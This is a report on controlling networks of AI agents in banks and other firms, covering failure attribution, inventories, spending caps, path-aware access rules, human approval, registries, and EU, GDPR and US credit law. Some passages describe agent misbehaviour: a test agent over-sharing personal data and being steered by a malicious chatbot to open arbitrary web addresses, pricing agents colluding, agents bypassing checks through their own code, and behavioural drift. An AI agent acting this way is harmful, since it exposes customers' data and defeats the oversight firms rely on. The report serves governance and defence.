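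Chen and colleagues added replay to their method. A model proposed up to three suspects, and the software reran the job with a suspect's input changed to steer it away from the mistake, then monitored the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy barely changed. They stopped after three steps because longer reruns increasingly varied for reasons unrelated to the correction. The test can therefore show that an agent behaved better after the correction, but not that the whole task would have succeeded. For their counterfactual test, Liao and colleagues have a model predict whether a correction would have worked instead of rerunning the job.

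Because outputs vary, the number of replays the bank needs depends on how often its agents would get the amount right without a correction. If they would do so in 40% of replays, a useless correction would appear to work 40% of the time. The chance of it appearing to work in all five of five independent replays is 0.4^5, or about 1%. The bank therefore needs several replays with the correction and several without it.

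The point of no return is even harder to establish. One successful rerun shows that the task was still recoverable after a given step, but no number of failed reruns proves that it wasn't. If the agents still had a 14% chance of recovering, 20 reruns would all fail about 5% of the time.

Researchers can avoid disputes over which agent caused a failure by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then plants an error. This method has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. A bank could do the same with successful refunds in a test system and measure how often its attribution tool finds the planted error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but the score would at least come from the bank's own agents and tasks.

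### Using the results in an investigation

None of these benchmarks consists of real cases from a bank or hospital. ASCon's step accuracy fell by about two-thirds from one set of research tasks to another, so its 63.3% score is a poor guide to how often it would find the error in a refund. Even if a tool kept the 46.7% step accuracy that CoLFA reached on Who&When, a bank that accepted its answers for 1,000 failed refunds would pursue the wrong step in 533 of them. Luo and colleagues also haven't tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies makes the tasks succeed.

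These tools are better suited to producing a shortlist for a human investigator. In and colleagues found that combining answers from different developers' models matched the experts' rankings of faulty steps better than asking one model several times. An investigator could run two or three models on the log, check the flagged steps against the original records, and replay the most likely ones.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure doesn't settle who is legally at fault, so a court could still put most of the blame on the bank even if the vendor's agent made the earliest mistake. The bank and the vendor each also have a reason to prefer the definition of cause that blames the other. They could agree on a definition in their contract before anything goes wrong, or require every incident report to list all the agents that could have stopped the payment.

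## Controls for large groups of agents within and between firms

A bank needs to know which agents it runs before it can list those that could have stopped a payment. Keeping track of them gets harder as its teams build their own agents and its suppliers add agents to software the bank already uses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. The framework covers most of the controls a single firm needs.

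### Inventories, budgets and automatic stops

IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. Each identity should be linked to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A regulated firm would do better to name a person for each identity, because a supervising agent can't answer a regulator's questions and a department may have nobody who feels responsible.

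Kaptein and colleagues describe how software could enforce such an inventory. Each entry lists an agent's purpose, risk class, owner and tools, and includes a hash of the agent's definition. Before a task begins, the software recalculates the hash and blocks the agent from starting if the definition has changed or the owner's name is missing. Every change, even to the agent's instructions, requires a new entry. If the payments agent's $10,000 limit were part of its definition, nobody could raise it without leaving a record.

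Firms can then set limits on agents by use. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The drug company MSD instead confines each supplier's agents to that supplier's own product unless MSD decides otherwise.

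A spending budget limits the cost of a repeated error. Suppose the payments agent keeps refunding $4,800 instead of $480, and the bank caps its refunds at $50,000 a day. The agent could make ten such refunds, totaling $48,000, before the cap blocked the eleventh. The bank would have overpaid $43,200. Without the cap, the same fault would cost it $4.32 million across 1,000 customers. But the cap has to leave room for normal business. A bank that refunds $2 million on an ordinary day needs a daily cap above that amount, so it also needs an hourly cap or an alert for unusual amounts.

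Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company in another IMDA case study, sets a budget for each task. Before the monthly payroll run, the human resources director sets a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any transfer above it. Firms can also limit an agent's working hours, the number of steps it takes, or how often it calls a tool.

Automatic stops catch behavior that a budget doesn't, such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden database. IMDA suggests halting the agent until a person has reviewed the problem, and denying its requests by default when no reviewer is available. Kaptein and colleagues would also block every agent if the checking software failed. That is reasonable for refunds, which can wait an hour, but a hospital needs staff who can take over by hand. IMDA warns that people may forget how to do critical work that agents normally do.

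IMDA also recommends removing identities that a firm no longer needs, but gives no timetable. A bank could suspend any agent that has been idle for 90 days and delete its credentials some months later. Suspending it first is safer, because another agent may depend on it for a job that runs only at year-end.

### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Most access rules apply to one action at a time. An agent that writes reports at a bank may need to read customer records and email people outside the bank. Each action is fine on its own, but if the agent reads the records and then sends an email, customer data may be leaving the bank. A rule that doesn't account for earlier actions must either allow both or ban one of them. A filter that searches emails for account numbers would miss a summary of a customer's debts that didn't include any.

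Kaptein and colleagues would therefore check each proposed action against the path, meaning the steps the agent has already taken. They write each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. It depends on four inputs:

| Input | In the email example |
|---|---|
| A, the agent and its registered details | A report-writing agent |
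| P, the steps so far | It read customer records |
| s*, the proposed next action | Send an email outside the bank |
| Σ, a shared record covering all the firm's agents | The sensitivity of the data each task has used, and any information barriers involved |

The shared record matters when another agent took the relevant step, as can happen with advisers and traders whom a firm must keep apart.

One of the proposed rules scores an outside email by the most sensitive data the agent has used so far, as a share of the highest possible level. If the customer records rate 4 out of 5, the score is 0.8. A second rule raises the score steadily as the agent approaches its maximum number of steps, so 30 steps out of 100 gives 0.3. The software then estimates the chance that the email breaks at least one rule:

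v = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.86

If the agent had used no sensitive data, the same email would score 0.3. The bank chooses what happens at each level. It might let scores below 0.5 pass, ask a person about scores from 0.5 to 0.8, and block anything higher.

These scores look more precise than they are. The multiplication assumes that violations of different rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to give 0.65, so together they could hold up an action that none would stop alone. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores reflect how serious a concern is, not how often a violation occurs, because nobody has enough labeled runs to calibrate them. They report no experiments, and two of the three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind.

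Most practical rules would be yes-or-no tests, which largely avoid the calibration problem. One such rule, which would have stopped the $4,800 refund, would block any refund unless an earlier step confirmed that the amount matched the customer's claim.

Violations are harder to detect when agents delegate work. Suppose the report-writing agent asks a sub-agent to summarize the customer records, then emails the summary. The step of reading the records is in the sub-agent's path, so the email will look harmless unless the software copies information from that path to the first agent's. Kaptein and colleagues would copy at least the highest sensitivity level and any information barriers involved. They leave open what else to copy, and whether a sub-agent's violation should also count against the agent that delegated the work. Counting it against both would record one violation twice, but counting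 it only against the sub-agent would let the first agent keep a clean record by delegating its riskiest steps.

They also leave open how the method would work between firms. The bank can't see each step of the vendor's agent or block the next one. At best it gets logs afterwards, which can reveal a violation but not prevent it. Even inside the bank, an agent that writes and runs its own code might bypass the check.

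### Human approval and its limits

IMDA would require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a system outside its normal work. Users could add their own limits. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Human approval is harder to rely on when agents propose many actions. If a bank's agents propose 10,000 refunds a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take about 83 hours, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. If software selects the 2% that look unusual, one person can review them in under two hours, but the bank then depends on the software to select the refunds that need review.

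Approval can also come too late. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent may have broken a rule before it reaches the approval step, and that an attacker could lead it there through a series of harmless-looking actions. The reviewer sees only the last request unless the software also shows the earlier actions.

Experiments suggest that even experts defer to a machine's wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. These figures don't transfer to refunds, where a reviewer only compares two amounts, but the radiologists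 were rating scans themselves, which demands more attention than approving an agent's request.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. A reviewer who approves every proposal in two seconds is probably not reading them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is rarely wrong. A bank can check by planting false requests among the real ones, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage X-rays. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the bank can estimate that the reviewer catches about 60% of similar errors.

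Better-designed approval requests also help. Tencent's coding agent can read files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. If a command looks suspicious, the agent must ask again even if the user has already approved similar ones.

An approver with no real control may be blamed for an error she couldn't have caught. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research. If the refunds manager has three seconds for each request and misses an error, the bank did more to cause the miss than she did, because it set her workload.

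### Identifiers and registries

A bank's own inventory of agents doesn't help when a vendor's agent brings in a third company's agent that the bank doesn't know about. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that it could also link a sub-agent's activities to the agent that started it.

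With an identifier of this kind, the bank would know whom to contact when something goes wrong. The identifier would have to work across the internet. South and colleagues distinguish such global identifiers from local ones, which mean something only within one organization's systems. The bank's label "payments-agent" is local, and a vendor may well use the same one.

Identifiers for AI agents are still only proposals. Developers and deployers would issue them, and firms could refuse to do business with agents that lack one. This gives banks some leverage, since they can reject requests from unidentified agents without waiting for a law. Requiring identifiers is harder for a service that also deals with ordinary software, which doesn't have them. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

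A registry would let others look up an agent's identifier. The design in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) has one authority that checks new agents and another that issues their digital certificates. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes software with a website for browsing agents and an interface for other programs. The software shows that such an index is feasible, but it becomes useful to a bank only when it lists most of the agents the bank deals with and someone checks the entries.

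Governments could run registries too. The EU AI Act has a registration requirement, but it applies to providers of listed high-risk systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU register records that a system exists and who provides it. The paper argues for tying each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. In the refund case, the bank could then see which company is responsible for the third agent and whether that company had authorized it to read merchant records.

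### Markets for delegated work

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, go well beyond identification. They want agents to hire one another in open markets, with rules that software enforces. If the bank bought its record lookup this way, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The bank's agent advertises the job and states what proof of correct work it will accept.
2. Vendors' agents bid, and the bank's agent chooses one by price, speed and reputation.
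3. The winner puts down a bond, which a program on a shared ledger holds along with the bank's payment.
4. The vendor's agent returns the figure with the proof. If it used a third company's agent, it checks that agent's work and adds a signed report.
5. The bank accepts the figure or challenges it within a set period by putting down a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

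Two further controls cover longer chains. At a "liability firebreak", an agent must either accept full liability for everything its sub-agents do or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, the agent's operator would have to accept the liability. "Circuit breakers" would cancel access tokens along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly fell or the agent behaved suspiciously.

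The firebreak is the most useful of these ideas for a regulated firm, and a bank could write it into an ordinary contract today. The bonds are less convincing. In the sample bid from Tomašev and colleagues, a coding agent charges $5 and posts a 50-cent bond. That would hardly deter a vendor from an error that costs $4,320, and few vendors would post a bond of thousands of dollars to look up one transaction. Reputation scores are also weak because an agent can raise its score by accepting only easy jobs.

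Nobody runs such a market yet, and the proposal reports no trial. The market would need operators, certifiers and dispute panels. A2A doesn't support the verification step, because it treats a task as complete once the agent that did it marks it complete.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) addresses a more distant risk, that many limited agents working together could match the full range of human abilities without anyone noticing. It proposes keeping agent markets separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people check payments and messages before they take effect.

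*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects real-time human oversight to be impossible in many cases because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. It also argues that an agent market fully sealed off from the human economy would have no value. For example, a refund has to reach the customer's account. A workable system of oversight would let small payments through under fixed limits and hold large ones for a person to review, much as a careful bank would.

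### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is much closer to current practice. Minister Josephine Teo launched it on January 22, 2026, according to her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

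IMDA's framework asks firms to assess and limit risks in advance, make people accountable, use technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. Each firm runs the controls itself. For agents that other companies supply, IMDA recommends contract terms on security and performance, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the tools it calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the firm should find another supplier, build its own agent, or keep sensitive data away from the supplier's agent. The advice is sensible, but a small insurer may have little power to demand these measures from suppliers.

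Companies have tried many of the individual controls, and the framework describes their experience mostly favorably. The case studies include more information on savings than on errors. For example, Dayos reports cutting license costs by $121,000 a year but gives no error rate for the requests its agent handles alone.

Google and Singapore government agencies jointly tested agents that operate a web browser the way a person would. An agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the applications didn't need. Judging from its reasoning log, it sometimes treated everything it had been given as information it had to pass on. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses.

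### Failures that no single firm can see

Suppose the vendor's agent misreads one amount in every 10,000, and fifty banks each send it 1,000 requests a day. Each bank sees the error about once every ten days and may treat it as a one-off. Across all fifty banks, the error happens about five times a day. Only the vendor can see this pattern, and only if the banks report their cases to it.

The problem is wider when many vendors build on the same AI model. Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that one flaw could cause failures across a whole market. Sharing a model also weakens the common safeguard of having a second agent check the first. Two agents that each misread 1% of amounts independently will both be wrong about once in 10,000 cases, but if they run on the same model and misread the same documents, both could be wrong once in 100.

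Using a different model for the check helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. The study examined single answers to test questions rather than agents working in banks. Even so, a bank that wants an independent check on the vendor's figure should use ordinary software to compare it with the customer's claim.

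Agents at separate firms can also produce a bad result together while each does its job. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents that watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being instructed to collude. Researchers have studied this in older pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. A criminal could also deliberately split a job among agents at five firms, giving each a piece that looks harmless. One firm's logs would not show the whole scheme, so someone would have to combine records from several firms.

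### Cost, surveillance and the advantage of size

Within a firm, Kaptein and colleagues expect checks to add little to the time an agent's model already takes, though they haven't measured this. Staff are a larger expense, because someone has to write the rules, review unusual cases and keep the inventory up to date. Tomašev and colleagues worry that thorough verification between firms could become a luxury good, and that agents competing on price would skip it. They would make certain checks compulsory for financial transactions and health data, and exempt trivial tasks. That is a fair division, because payments need limits even at a small bank and a one-cent lookup doesn't need a dispute panel.

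The surveillance objection is stronger, because a registry that links each action to a user would let whoever runs it see which lender a person approached or which clinic her agent contacted. Combining firms' records to catch shared failures creates the same risk. Most of the benefit doesn't require a central record of activity. A registry can list agents and the companies responsible for them, while each firm keeps its own logs and releases them only for a particular investigation. Banks could report the vendor's misread amounts without naming any customers.

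Large firms would find most of these schemes easier to comply with than small ones would. They can pay for certification, post bonds and wait while an agent builds a reputation, while a new vendor with a better agent might never get its first job. A large technology company that ran the main registry could also slow a rival's registration. Regulators could reduce the problem by keeping registration cheap and having a body independent of the vendors run it. They could limit compulsory registration to the uses where Chan thinks identifiers are most warranted, such as financial transactions and contact with real people. The vendor in the refund case would probably have to register, but a small firm whose agent only sorts its own email would not.

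## Logs, explanations and audits required for automated decisions

A firm's duties to keep logs, explain outcomes and commission audits depend on what its agents decide and whom the decision affects. Using a network of agents does not by itself create these duties. For the $4,800 refund, they are fairly light. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents that process refunds under the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which require that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The Act's heavier rules on logs and human oversight would apply only if the agent also contributed to decisions about credit or insurance.

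Suppose a customer asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's lending agent takes the application and asks a vendor's agent for a credit score. The vendor's agent, which runs on another company's AI model, reads the customer's bank statements and returns a score of 540. The lending agent refuses the loan because the bank's cutoff is 600, and nobody at the bank looks at the case.

### When the EU rules start to apply

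The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Firms originally had until August 2, 2026 to comply with the high-risk rules, and many guides still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline in July because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as lending or recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment also clarified the grace period for systems already on the market. These systems generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. An agent may lose that exemption soon because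 vendors often revise models, instructions and tools.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

The Act regulates AI systems and has no separate category for agents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it professionally. A bank that builds a lending agent only for its own use is therefore both provider and deployer. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties.

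| What the bank does | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's credit-scoring agent as sold | Vendor | Bank |
| Puts its own name on the scoring agent | Bank | Bank |
| Substantially modifies the scoring agent | Bank | Bank |
| Uses a general office assistant to score applicants | Bank | Bank |
| Builds a lending agent that relies on the vendor's score | Bank for the lending agent, vendor for the scoring agent | Bank |

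Providers must manage risks, write the technical documentation and show before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, they assess this themselves, without an outside auditor.

A bank can become a provider without intending to. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an annotated copy of the amended law, includes the case of a company that changes an ordinary system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If a bank licenses an assistant to summarize documents and someone in the lending department tells it to rate applicants from 1 to 10, the bank takes on a provider's duties even though the software hasn't changed. An orchestrating agent could bring about the same change by sending loan applications to an agent that the bank had approved only for summaries. The Act has no special rule for a change of purpose that no employee chose. The bank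 should assume that the change counts as its own, since both agents operate under its authority.

When a bank becomes the provider this way, the original provider must help it. Under the July amendment, this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

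A disclaimer in the contract may not be enough to qualify for that exception. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently across its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If a vendor's terms forbid credit decisions but its other materials show the agent rating borrowers, the vendor could be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The bank should therefore keep copies of the vendor's instructions and sales material as well as the contract.

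It remains unclear whether a chain of agents is one AI system or several. If the lending agent and the scoring agent form one system, the bank may be the provider of the whole system and the vendor a component supplier. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

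### What the AI Act requires on logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and help the provider monitor the system after launch and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a credit-scoring agent has to work out which events are relevant.

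Article 12 does not mention handoffs, so a log could plausibly satisfy its wording without naming the principal or the parent task. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the Act, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This interpretation is reasonable, since a limit that is not passed from one agent to the next creates the kind of risk the logs are meant to reveal, but no court will test it before the rules apply. A bank that wants records of handoffs should ask for them in its contracts.

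Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. Both duties cover only logs the company controls. Banks and other financial institutions keep theirs as part of the records that financial law already requires, often for years.

The bank can lose part of the evidence for a decision if its vendor keeps logs for less time than it does. If the bank refuses the loan on January 10 and the customer complains in September, the bank will still have the score of 540. But the vendor may have deleted its log in July, including the record of how its agent read the bank statements. If the vendor's agent had delegated that task to a third company, that company might have had no duty under the Act to keep anything. The bank can prevent this with a contract term that requires everyone in the chain to keep logs for as long as it does.

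### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

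The Act does not require someone to approve every loan. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and only remote biometric identification normally needs two people to confirm a result. Nannini and colleagues think that when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable, reviewing it afterwards is not enough and a person must be able to step in first. To limit delays, they suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action under review. While a loan officer considers the score of 540, for example, the agents could continue checking the customer's identity.

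A stop button is harder to provide in a network. If the bank halts its lending agent, the vendor's agent may carry on with requests it has already received. The bank needs a way to cancel those too, or at least to ignore the replies.

Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. A bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

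### Agents whose behavior drifts

Nannini and colleagues argue that if nobody can trace how a high-risk agent's behavior drifts after launch, its provider cannot meet the Act's essential requirements and cannot lawfully put it on the EU market.

The argument starts from the assessment that the provider carries out before launch. A substantial modification is a later change that the assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. It normally requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues sort changes in behavior into three groups:

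| Change | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected adaptation | The agent chooses among documented tools | No new assessment, if the provider tested for it |
| Continued learning | The agent retrains itself on the bank's customers | May be a substantial modification |
| Emergent drift | The agent's stored memories gradually make it stricter | Hard to tell |

A provider that cannot detect emergent drift does not know whether its original assessment still describes the agent, so it cannot show that the requirements on accuracy, logging, oversight and monitoring are met.

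The reasoning is sound, but much of it depends on the word "untraceable." A provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't prove that the agent complies. It is harder to say how much tracing is enough, and the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The conclusion is also a legal interpretation that no ruling or enforcement case supports.

The paper is wrong about timing. It describes the requirements as "already binding" and calls its conclusion the current legal position. When it appeared in April 2026, the high-risk rules were still due to start in August, and lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027. The paper notes elsewhere that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. Until December 2027, a drifting credit agent may break other laws, but not these articles.

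Fairly simple methods can detect some drift. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and monitoring against the original assessment. The bank could also rerun 500 stored applications every month. If an unchanged agent approves 296 to 304 of them on repeated runs, and the live agent approves only 260 this month, something has changed. The test must use the live agent's current memory to catch drift caused by what the agent has stored. Even then, it will miss a change that affects only unusual applicants outside the 500.

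Drift in the vendor's agent is harder for the bank to handle because the bank can't take a snapshot of software it doesn't run. It can send the vendor the same test cases and require a version number with every reply. The law is also unclear. A company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, but if the agent drifted because of what it learned from the bank's customers, it is hard to say that either company made the change. Nannini and colleagues trace this problem to EU product law, whose test for modified products was written with separate software updates in mind.

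### What each company does not know

The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assumes each can manage its share of the risk, even though model providers have most of the technical knowledge, while system providers and deployers know more about how an agent is used. Agents widen these gaps in knowledge, Gardhouse and colleagues argue, because some risks appear only once a model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting.

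In the loan example, the model's developer may know that the model sometimes misreads tables. The vendor knows it uses the model to read bank statements. Only the bank knows that many of its applicants are freelancers with irregular deposits. Each fact looks harmless alone, but together they suggest the agents will turn down freelancers who could repay.

Banks have bought credit scores from outside companies for decades, so they had this problem before they used agents. Agents make it worse because they involve more companies and change more often. Gardhouse and colleagues don't measure the gap, but the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Nannini and colleagues cite, offers some evidence. It covered 30 agent products and found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Those figures cover only public disclosures, so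 a large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

The Act closes part of the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If the bank is the provider of its lending agent, it can use this rule to demand the vendor's known error rates for irregular income.

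The rule seems unworkable for a supplier that an agent finds on its own. Two companies can't sign an agreement in the second between one agent reading another's card and sending it a loan application. To comply, a bank would have to limit its high-risk agents to suppliers that have already signed agreements. It would lose some flexibility but would know who was handling its customers' data.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

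The GDPR already applies to the refused loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

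A $480 refund would rarely affect anyone significantly enough for the duty to apply, but refusing a loan usually does. A company that uses an agent still has this duty. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that the company that deploys an agent and determines the purposes of the processing remains legally responsible for that processing.

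When one company scores the customer and another refuses the loan, it is less obvious who made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the details secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

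The court disagreed. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the company that received it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a person refused a loan could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank didn't have the details and SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide them, since it hadn't refused the loan.

The vendor's scoring agent is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the lending agent refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants who score below 600, the score practically determines the outcome, and the vendor probably makes an Article 22 decision each time it returns one. The vendor has a much better argument that it does not if the lending agent refuses only 550 of them. The court set no percentage. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case,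 so the ruling does not settle cases between these two examples. The bank should record how often its final decisions depart from the vendor's score, because that figure will largely determine which company has to answer the customer.

Article 22 can still apply to the bank even if a person signs off on every refusal. Data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have real influence on the result, so review by a loan officer who never overrules the score does little to take the decision outside the article's scope.

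In February 2025, the court defined what an explanation must contain in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a firm could show how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the bank uses agents, it could rerun the application several times with regular deposits instead of irregular ones and report whether the refusal stands.

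These rules may loosen. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making it easier to rely on a contract to justify a fully automated decision. The UK has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

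American law has required explanations for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The lender must also keep the application and the information it used for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

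The reasons a bank gives for refusing a loan must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. Suppose an American bank runs the same two agents and tells a customer that his income is too low. If the vendor's agent actually lowered his score because of irregular deposits, the lending agent's notice is wrong, even if the error was unintentional. The bank should therefore take the reasons from the factors that went into the score, not from an agent's account of the refusal.

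The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgment to give reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed. This rule also suits a chain of agents well. If the score of 540 led to the refusal, the bank must give the factors behind the score, though the vendor may be the only one that knows them. If the applicant passed that stage and the lending agent then refused because of an unpaid debt, the bank must cite the debt.

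In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that a lender can't excuse vague reasons for refusing credit by arguing that its algorithm is too complex. A circular is only guidance that a later administration can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. A bank that can't get reasons from its vendor therefore shouldn't use the vendor's agent to refuse credit. If the score comes from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the bank to name the bureau.

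### California and Colorado

Two states have broader rules that businesses must comply with by January 1, 2027. The regulations of California's privacy agency cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making on matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. By that date, a business already using such technology must notify people in advance, explain on request how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

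A business can avoid these duties if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy law also exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, including most of a bank's loan files. The duties would still apply to an agent that screens the bank's job applicants.

Colorado's law is broader in both respects. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026), the new law covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, whereas California's rules apply only when the tool largely replaces the human. If a loan officer reads the score of 540,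 thinks about it and refuses the loan, California's rules probably don't apply, but Colorado's law might.

According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must give consumers notice and further disclosures after an adverse outcome. The trade publication CFO Dive (2026) reports that the deployer has 30 days after the decision to describe the tool's role in it.

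The new law drops some of the old one's requirements, including impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It also replaces joint and several liability with comparative fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $10,000 and finds the bank 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. The applicant could have collected the full amount from the bank under the old rule, but now the bank would normally owe $6,000 and the applicant would have to pursue the vendor for the rest. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

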